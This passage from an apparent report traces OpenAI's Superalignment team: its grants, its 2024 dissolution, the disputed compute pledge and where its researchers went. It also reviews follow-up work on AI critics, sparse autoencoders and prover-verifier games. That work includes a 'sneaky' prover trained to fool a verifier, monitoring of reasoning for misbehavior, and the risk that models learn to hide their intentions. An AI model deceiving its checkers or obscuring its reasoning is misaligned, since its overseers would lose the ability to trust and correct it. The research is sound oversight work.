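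Besides money, OpenAI promised winners access to a Slack workspace with other recipients, OpenAI researchers and other people working on alignment. It also planned office hours and other chances to discuss research with its staff. For someone new to the field, this contact might have been as valuable as part of the grant, because an experienced researcher can point out that an experiment has already failed elsewhere or that a result would not matter even if it held up.

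OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, about a month after TTIC's award. The office hours were the part of the offer most at risk because, unlike the grant payments, they depended on who still worked at the company. OpenAI had described them only as a plan, and its pages for the program don't record whether they took place.

### Payment and renewal

OpenAI designed the fellowship to last one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue it "if this goes well". It didn't say what would count as going well, and it didn't set aside money for a second year or give a date for deciding.

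The program's pages don't list a second round of grants. In September 2025, the main page of OpenAI's grants site still invited applications by February 18, 2024. In June 2026, the original announcement still described only the first round and included no list of recipients or evaluation of the results. OpenAI would probably have updated at least one of these pages if it had opened a new public round. It could have extended individual grants privately, and it has since funded outside safety research under other names, including the fellowship it announced in April 2026.

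It is harder to tell whether OpenAI paid every award after it dissolved the team. The tax return shows that $4.9 million went to US institutions during 2024, but it gives the year of each payment and not the month. Some payments may well have gone out before the team closed in May, because TTIC dates its award to April and OpenAI aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. Nothing in the return indicates that OpenAI canceled a grant, but neither canceled grants nor installments due in 2025 would appear there.

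The return accounts for about half of the $10 million. The rest should include most of the fellowships and any awards outside the United States, but the nonprofit reported no 2024 grants to individuals or foreign organizations. Another part of OpenAI may have paid these awards. Some fellowship money may have gone through universities, since Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, the value of a fellowship. The nonprofit labeled both payments as research grants, so the match could be a coincidence.

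The numbers are consistent with a program that awarded its full budget. If each of the 14 payments was one award, about $5.07 million remains for the other 36 of the 50 awards, or roughly $141,000 each. That is slightly less than one fellowship, which would make sense if most of the remaining winners were graduate students. The numbers would also fit if Schmidt's $5 million went to the nonprofit and paid for the grants to US institutions, while OpenAI's business paid for the rest. But both calculations start from the $10 million OpenAI promised, so they can't establish how much it actually paid.

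Even if OpenAI paid every award in full, the original funding was due to end before December 2026. A one-year fellowship that began in spring or summer 2024 would have ended by summer 2025, and a two-year grant by summer 2026. Anyone who continued the work after that would have needed another source of funding or a job in the field.

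## The team's end in 2024 and where its researchers went

When the Superalignment team published its first paper, the weak-to-strong paper, three weeks after Thanksgiving 2023, it had in practice lost one of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever. That November, Sutskever had voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever expressed regret and left the board. Some reports later said Sutskever was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said that he never returned to work at OpenAI and had no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving.

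### Departures in early 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two of the paper's twelve authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported the firings for The Information in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, but could not establish what the two men had allegedly leaked. They described Izmailov as a researcher on reasoning who had also spent time on the safety team, so he had apparently moved to other work before OpenAI fired him. Hemmadi (2024) summarized the news on April 12 in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*.

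Aschenbrenner later gave his account in a podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key technical secrets. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to some board members and received a formal warning from HR. Several months later, OpenAI fired him over a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers. He said the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, by 2027 or 2028. He considered that timeline already public because OpenAI had announced a goal of solving alignment in four years.

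He said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. He also said that a company lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, and a dismissed employee has obvious reasons to tell the story this way. Still, if the lawyer did ask about the team's loyalty, some people at the company distrusted the team itself by then.

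Two other safety researchers left around the same time. William Saunders resigned early in the year, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit in April. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

### The week of May 14

Sutskever announced on May 14 that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade. Leike followed within hours, posting only "I resigned". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, noted that Sutskever did not present his exit as a protest. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, praised its leaders, and said he would pursue a personally important project.

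Leike explained his resignation on Friday, May 17. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*). For the past few months, he wrote, his team had been "sailing against the wind". It had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and the research had become increasingly hard to do. He did not say that the research had reached a dead end, and within two weeks he had taken a job where he could continue it.

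People leaving OpenAI were rarely so blunt in public. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. The agreements help explain why most of what outsiders know about the team's last months comes from anonymous sources.

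OpenAI dissolved the team that same Friday, a little over ten months into its four-year plan. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn described a more abrupt change, in which OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, after Leike and Sutskever had left that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had already begun to move people before the two leaders resigned.

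### Where OpenAI said the work would go

Altman first replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. On Saturday he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer. They thanked Leike, wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model", and called for rigorous testing and a very tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on making more powerful future models safe toward testing the models OpenAI was already developing. That would have been a real change, because the Superalignment team existed to prepare for systems that nobody could yet test.

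Some observers thought the reorganization might help. Holmes argued this in The Information, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and according to Axios, all three companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the organization rather than in a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. OpenAI's experience counts against that argument, since Superalignment was a dedicated team led by a cofounder, with a public promise of computing power, and it still could not get the resources. But researchers inside a product-focused group would have even less protection for work whose benefits are years away.

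Later in May, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders, to make recommendations on the company's critical safety and security decisions. The committee did not do research on controlling superhuman systems, so Fortune's (2024) description of it as a new team with the same job as the Superalignment team is misleading.

The departures continued through the summer. In August Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, published his estimate and named eight who had left, including three more of the weak-to-strong paper's co-authors, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo was counting a broader group than the Superalignment team, and he had left OpenAI in April, so his figure is an informed estimate rather than a staff record. He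 described the exits as "people sort of individually giving up" and said the company's growing caution about publishing research on risks had had a chilling effect. He also said some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

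OpenAI closed two more teams with related missions. It dissolved AGI Readiness in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, reports that Superalignment had no named successor and does not include Mission Alignment among OpenAI's safety teams. Arb Research's description fits the research better, because in 2025 OpenAI had an Alignment team and groups for interpretability, robustness and oversight, whose members published steadily. OpenAI had no public plan for solving alignment, though one of its researchers, Boaz Barak, had offered personal views.

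OpenAI therefore continued some of this work, as it had said it would, but without the team's goal, deadline or claim on computing power. In 2026, when reporters from the New Yorker asked to speak with researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. The reply misdescribed what OpenAI's researchers were publishing, but it suggests that little of the 2023 language remained in how the company described itself.

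### The fate of the compute pledge

Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team never got near the promised 20%. They said that it got its computing power through the same budget as other teams, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Teams that needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

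The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five backed Leike's account and said that access worsened after the fight over Altman's job in November 2023. With Sutskever gone, they said, the team had nobody influential enough to secure its share. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If it began in November, the power struggle was the main cause, whereas a shortage from the first weeks would mean that OpenAI had never built the pledge into its budget. One source also told Kahn that there were never clear rules for calculating the 20%, which fits the second explanation better.

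OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and Altman and Brockman gave no figures in their public reply to Leike. The evidence against the company is still fairly strong. Six people made the same central claim to Kahn, Leike had complained about compute under his own name, and the New Yorker later put the share at around 1% to 2%. These accounts may draw on some of the same people, in which case they would not be fully independent.

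It is less clear that OpenAI broke the exact words of its promise. Only ten months of the four years had passed when it dissolved the team, and one version of the pledge did not reserve the compute for any particular team, so OpenAI could in principle have used the rest on other teams by July 2027. By 2026 it no longer described its safety work in the pledge's terms, and without a published total, nobody outside the company could check whether it was keeping the promise.

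One of Kahn's sources said the shortage also held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team had planned to run automated researchers at enormous scale, and the weak-to-strong experiments needed far less compute. The papers it finished therefore show what it could do with limited compute and are a poor test of the original plan.

### What happened to the twelve authors

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization," published in December 2023, lists twelve authors, roughly half of the team. Seven of them had left OpenAI by late August 2024, less than nine months later. The list is a fairer sample than the most public departures, which accounts of the team's end tend to focus on, because it was fixed before anyone knew who would leave.

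Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, in May 2024, and Arb Research lists him as leading one of Anthropic's alignment teams in 2025. Kirchner also went to Anthropic, where the two worked together on weak-to-strong training in 2026. Three of the authors were still doing safety research at OpenAI in 2025. Arb Research names Leo Gao among the company's safety researchers and lists two papers, one led by Bowen Baker on monitoring AI models' written reasoning for misbehavior and one led by Manas Joglekar on training models to confess when they have broken the rules.

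Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile cited by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models for the government, but he lost the post almost immediately. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal battle with the administration over military uses of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's milder account, in which Burns was still completing the paperwork and preparation for the job when officials chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead.

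Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The headline of an article by Vance from that year describes the company as a new research lab focused on AGI. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm based on his expectations for AI.

The table lists the latest dated record of each author's work. "Unknown" means this record ends with the person leaving a job or with the 2023 paper, so the person may still work in the field.

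| Author | Latest record | Source and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Alignment research at Anthropic | *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026 | Safety research |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Alignment research at Anthropic | *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026 | Safety research |
| Bowen Baker | Monitoring of AI reasoning at OpenAI | Arb Research, 2025 | Safety research |
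| Leo Gao | Safety research at OpenAI | Arb Research, 2025 | Safety research |
| Manas Joglekar | Honesty training at OpenAI | Arb Research, 2025 | Safety research |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founder of Safe Superintelligence | Vance, 2024 | Elsewhere in AI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Founder of an investment firm | His podcast interview, 2024 | Outside research |
| Collin Burns | Left Anthropic, then lost a government post | MeriTalk, 2026 | Unknown |
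| Pavel Izmailov | Fired by OpenAI | Woo and Palazzolo, April 2024 | Unknown |
| Jeffrey Wu | Left OpenAI | Goldman, August 2024 | Unknown |
| Yining Chen | Author at OpenAI | Weak-to-strong paper, December 2023 | Unknown |
| Adrien Ecoffet | Author at OpenAI | Weak-to-strong paper, December 2023 | Unknown |

Five of the authors work in safety research, one works elsewhere in AI, one has left research, and the current work of the other five is unknown. Between 42% and 83% therefore stayed in safety research, depending on how many of those five did. Even the lower figure assumes that the three people at OpenAI did not change jobs during 2026. Sutskever is counted as "elsewhere in AI" because his company's purpose is to build superintelligence, but the company says it wants to do so safely, and someone who takes that at face value could count him as a safety researcher.

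### Who was new to safety

At least five of the twelve were already working on alignment before they joined the team, so their staying in the field is not evidence that OpenAI drew new machine learning experts into it, as it had hoped to. Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment before the team existed, and Wu was second author on the InstructGPT paper. Gao had published work in 2022 on what goes wrong when a model is optimized too hard for a reward model's scores. Burns, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, had developed a way to use a model's internal activity to find what it represents as true. Kirchner had worked on alignment independently and coauthored a study of the field's literature.

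Another five came from other areas of research, some closer to alignment than others. Sutskever had spent his career making AI more capable and had co-created AlexNet, the image classifier used as the weak teacher in the paper's vision experiment. Baker was known at OpenAI for training AI agents to play hide-and-seek. Izmailov had studied how neural networks generalize. Ecoffet had helped invent Go-Explore, an algorithm that mastered difficult video games, but had also written about how a learning system should act when it is unsure which moral theory is right.

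Aschenbrenner was new to alignment research but already interested in the cause. McKay noted in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking* that he had worked at the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. He had also complained in a 2023 essay that nobody was on the ball on alignment. The earlier careers of Chen and Joglekar are less clear, so they are not evidence either way.

| Background | Still in safety research | Elsewhere in AI or outside research | Unknown |
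|---|---|---|---|
| Already in safety (5) | Leike, Kirchner, Gao | None | Burns, Wu |
| New to safety research (5) | Baker | Sutskever, Aschenbrenner | Izmailov, Ecoffet |
| Background unclear (2) | Joglekar | None | Chen |

Only one of the five newcomers, Baker, is known to have been doing safety research in 2025, though Joglekar may have been as well. Most of those who stayed in the field had chosen it before OpenAI announced the team. The groups are so small that one more fact about Izmailov or Ecoffet would change the comparison considerably, and the comparison omits junior members who joined later for other projects. Baker already worked at OpenAI and might have moved to its existing alignment group even if the new team had never been formed. This evidence suggests that the team brought together existing alignment researchers more than it drew new people into the field, which is consistent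 with Leike's remark at the launch that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined.

### A loss to OpenAI and a gain to Anthropic

At least three of the seven authors who left OpenAI in 2024 went to Anthropic. Leike announced that he was going there "to continue the superalignment mission", and Fortune (2024) quoted his list of topics for the new team: scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. These were the main parts of the training plan he had drawn up at OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team, also joined Anthropic's alignment team later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

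Each of these moves leaves the number of safety researchers in the world unchanged, so looking only at OpenAI's losses or only at Anthropic's gains would be misleading. A researcher may also get more done after moving. Leike had spent his last months at OpenAI asking for computing power, and Anthropic, which wanted his agenda, was presumably more willing to provide it.

The researchers who left OpenAI lost access to its unpublished results, its internal code and the GPT-4 family of models on which they had run their experiments. The team's claim to a fifth of OpenAI's compute, whatever it had been worth, also ended. A group that has learned to work together loses something when half its members scatter, even if each finds a good job. This loss can't be measured from their later papers, because nobody knows what the team would have done if it had stayed together.

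If safety researchers mainly produce published methods, OpenAI loses little when they move to Anthropic, because any company can use the results. If their work also includes examining unreleased models and objecting when something looks wrong, they have to be inside the company that builds the models, since a researcher at Anthropic cannot delay a release at OpenAI. Kokotajlo raised a related problem when he warned those who remained against groupthink. What counts as a reasonable view at a company, he told Goldman, depends partly on what most people there believe, so every worried researcher who leaves makes it a little harder for the next one to voice the same worry.

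## The team's other papers and what became of them

Three more papers by Superalignment researchers came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI dissolved the team. They describe an AI critic that finds bugs in code, a method for splitting GPT-4's internal activity into millions of features, and a training game that rewards solutions a weaker model can check. Leike, who had left by then, is an author of all three. The critic and the training game were part of the team's plan for scalable oversight, and the work on GPT-4's features was part of its search for warning signs inside models.

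### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and the code ChatGPT wrote in response, then comments on the passages that look wrong. Unlike OpenAI's 2022 models that critiqued summaries, CriticGPT learned through RLHF, mostly on programming tasks from ChatGPT's training data.

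RLHF requires people to rank critiques, but someone who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique missed it. The researchers therefore had contractors plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and explain each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code for RLHF, knowing what a good one should mention. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

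For comparison, contractors from the pool used for ChatGPT's training also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. They could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did, but so did ordinary ChatGPT when the researchers asked it for a critique. Much of the advantage over people therefore came from GPT-4 itself. CriticGPT's special training still helped, as McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch planted bugs as often as CriticGPT.

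The researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier contractor had noticed. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63% of the time. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, raters preferred the results to unassisted human work 60% of the time, so adding a person did not raise the preference rate. Because people had already caught these bugs, they are a weak test of whether a critic can find what people miss.

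A better test used ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer using its critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who rated flawless answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those CriticGPT had flagged, but flagging suspicious answers is useful when there isn't time to check every answer twice.

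CriticGPT also invented bugs. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both a real problem and a false one. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages flagged

A higher λ favors longer critiques, which find more bugs and make more false claims. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of the false claims, and the edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They also did not test whether a model trained with the critic's help would write better code, because that would have cost too much.

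One experiment in the appendix had a less encouraging result. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct, without running the code, and an early critic gave them no significant help. This task was closer to the problem superalignment is about, because the contractors often couldn't tell which solution was correct. The critic couldn't find the bugs either. The researchers suspected the comparison was lopsided, because they had sampled many solutions to find such difficult pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

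The other result concerns Leike's proposal to check whether a critic leaves out problems it can detect, by comparing what a model can detect with what it writes. The researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from the original. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier was therefore a poor measure of what the model could detect, and the researchers left the question for later.

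### From research critic to code reviewer

In their acknowledgments, McAleese and colleagues thanked Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was beginning to build similar critics into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers.

The clearest successor to CriticGPT is an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Maja Trębacz, one of the CriticGPT paper's lead authors, led work on it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation, while the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. The researchers found that both abilities helped it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms.

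Deployment also gave a partial answer to the question about balance that the 2024 paper had left open. Programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that theirs would miss some bugs. They wanted comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They made the opposite trade-off for the automated checks used while training a coding model, trying to catch as many mistakes as possible. They kept the two jobs separate partly because a model trained heavily to pass a reviewer's checks may learn habits that make later reviews less useful.

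By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz said in a talk with the same title that it also checked every change inside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That is good evidence that programmers find the comments useful, but it provides little information about the bugs the reviewer misses, which matter more for safety.

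The same model writes and reviews the code, so it might overlook its own errors. Trębacz and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, so they looked instead at how people responded to the reviewer's comments. Of the comments on code written entirely by Codex, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of those on human-written code. They considered the reviewer similarly effective on both. In a separate test with known bugs, however, cutting the reviewer's thinking time hurt its performance more on AI-written code. Trębacz also said some people had begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe.

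In April 2026 her team published *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a second agent that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted environment. Users had previously made those decisions themselves. By deciding for the user, the system goes further than CriticGPT, which was supposed to help a person judge.

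OpenAI would probably have built some AI code reviewer without the Superalignment team. It began its critique research in 2022, and a code reviewer is clearly useful to a company that sells a coding agent. McAleese and colleagues listed the commercial value of less buggy code among their reasons for choosing programming. The team's more specific contribution was a way to train and test critics on realistic code, and at least one of its developers kept working on the problem at OpenAI.

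### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. A single number may respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes the list hard to interpret. One explanation is that the model represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and that only a few of these patterns are active at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to recover these patterns, called features, by rebuilding the list from a small number of them.

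Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a simple method to limit how many features are active:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here *x* is the model's activity and *z* lists the strength of every feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned numbers that convert activity into features and back, and *b* is a learned offset. Training makes the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. If *k* is 32, the autoencoder has to rebuild the activity from 32 features, however many it has. Earlier autoencoders mostly used a penalty that pushed all the strengths toward zero, including those that should have stayed large. Researchers had to adjust that penalty by trial and error to get the number of active features they wanted.

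Large autoencoders also tend to waste capacity on features that stop activating. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this happened to up to 90% of features without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). One of its features activated on phrases about people or things being flawed.

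To measure what the autoencoder lost, the researchers replaced GPT-4's own activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with the damage from deleting the activity completely. Deletion is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well on that measure. The researchers' compute comparison makes the result look much less impressive, but it is much easier to interpret.

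OpenAI also acknowledged the work's limits in its June 6, 2024, announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. Many of the features had no clear meaning, and the company had no good way to check its interpretations. A full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features, and even that would not explain how the model computes or uses those features. OpenAI hoped to use features to monitor and steer its models in the short term, and eventually to provide strong assurances about their behavior.

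Other groups would almost certainly have reached a similar result. Researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to language models since 2021, and the top-k method dates from 2013. Anthropic had announced millions of features from its Claude 3 Sonnet model a few weeks earlier, as Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had presented a different way to avoid shrinking the features. Gao and colleagues reported that this method's reconstructions were about as good as their own at the same sparsity. OpenAI contributed a reliable method for training very large autoencoders. It also released the code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2. Researchers were still testing the top-k design and its variants in 2026.

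### Later doubts about sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler tools could not. Using autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models, they tried to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the user had disguised it with an unfamiliar trick. This task was close to the monitoring OpenAI had hoped for.

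A linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Burns and colleagues had used in the weak-to-strong paper, was nearly perfect when applied to the model's raw activity. A detector that used only one autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new tricks. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the raw activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

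Smith and colleagues found one good use for the features, which was to reveal accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as formatting, that a detector might have learned by mistake. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on this kind of problem with simpler methods. They wrote in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that better reconstruction may not make an autoencoder more useful in practice. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity was one of the main advantages of OpenAI's method. Gao and colleagues had anticipated this problem and also tested their autoencoders in other ways.

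Those other tests have problems too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normally trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed or restricted at random values. If the standard scores measure whether an autoencoder has found the model's real features, the partly random versions should do much worse, but across several designs they came close to the normally trained ones on every score.

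| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that a trained autoencoder has found something real. It does not show that trained autoencoders find nothing real, because one of the "partly random" versions could still learn a good deal. That version let each feature's direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

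The same paper also reported better results for OpenAI's particular design, the top-k autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover them. When all the features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, top-k recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. The 2024 method did better than its later competitors, but even in a simple artificial setting it missed more than half the features, mostly the rare ones. That is a serious weakness for safety work, because the signs of a dangerous plan might also be rare.

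DeepMind's team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, especially for exploring strange, unexplained behavior. OpenAI also continued to study internal features. Arb Research lists *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, led by Miles Wang, among the company's 2025 safety papers. Researchers still use the method, but many no longer expect it to provide the strong assurances OpenAI hoped for.

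### Solutions a weaker model can check

In the last of the three papers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues began by training a GPT-4 model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

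To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between two models. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover has to get the verifier to accept either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role).

Each round has two stages. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier in either a helpful role, which calls for correct solutions, or a sneaky role, which calls for incorrect ones. If a solution scores 0.8 above the average for its problem, for example, the prover's reward is +0.8 when the solution suits its role and −0.8 when it does not. Any solution that scores below average gets −1. Both models then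 start again from their original state, and the verifier's next training set includes the new sneaky solutions.

The game is meant to produce completeness, meaning that the helpful prover always finds a correct solution and the verifier accepts it, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that both properties hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and neither side can gain by changing its own. The proof assumes provers that can produce any solution, which real models can't, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

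In practice, the method worked when the verifier was neither too weak nor too strong. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

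The readable style also helped people, who had taken no part in the training. In the main study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments under the 45-second limit. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers called this loss a legibility tax, a term from an earlier essay by Leike.

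The evidence about deception is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues wrote in their abstract that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers acknowledged that practice or fatigue might have affected the answers. All of the experiments also used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. The method needs known answers to tell the prover which solutions suit its role, so it can't be applied directly to questions that nobody can answer. Its value for superalignment depends on whether a readable style carries over from checkable problems to uncheckable ones, which the researchers did not test.

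Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021, drawing on 1980s computer science research about how a weak checker can verify the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The OpenAI researchers adapted the idea to large language models and tested it on people.

Direct successors are harder to identify here than for the critic. Kirchner went on to work on weak-to-strong training. Arb Research lists two related papers from 2025, *Neural Interactive Proofs* and *Prover-Estimator Debate*, both by people outside OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who coauthored the second, helped propose debate between AI systems as a safety method in 2018, so that paper may draw little on Superalignment's work.

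The problem has become more important, because rewarding models for answers that a program can check is now a standard stage of training. Kirchner and colleagues also warned that the most obvious remedy, training a model's working notes to be readable, might teach the model to hide its intentions. They wrote that it could be better to let the model reason freely and have a second model turn the result into a clear explanation. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI addressed a similar concern in 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

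## What the grant recipients produced, and whether they stayed

OpenAI's nonprofit lists only institutions on its tax return, so finding individual recipients requires searching university news pages, laboratory and personal websites, and paper acknowledgments. Those sources identify seven people, who together held five of the 50 awards.

Seven is a minimum, and the sample is skewed towards people who stayed in research, because the method mostly finds recipients who published, and they are more likely than the others to have stayed. A professor whose university issued a press release is easy to find, but a student who spent a year on a failed project and then took a job elsewhere may have left no public trace of the award.

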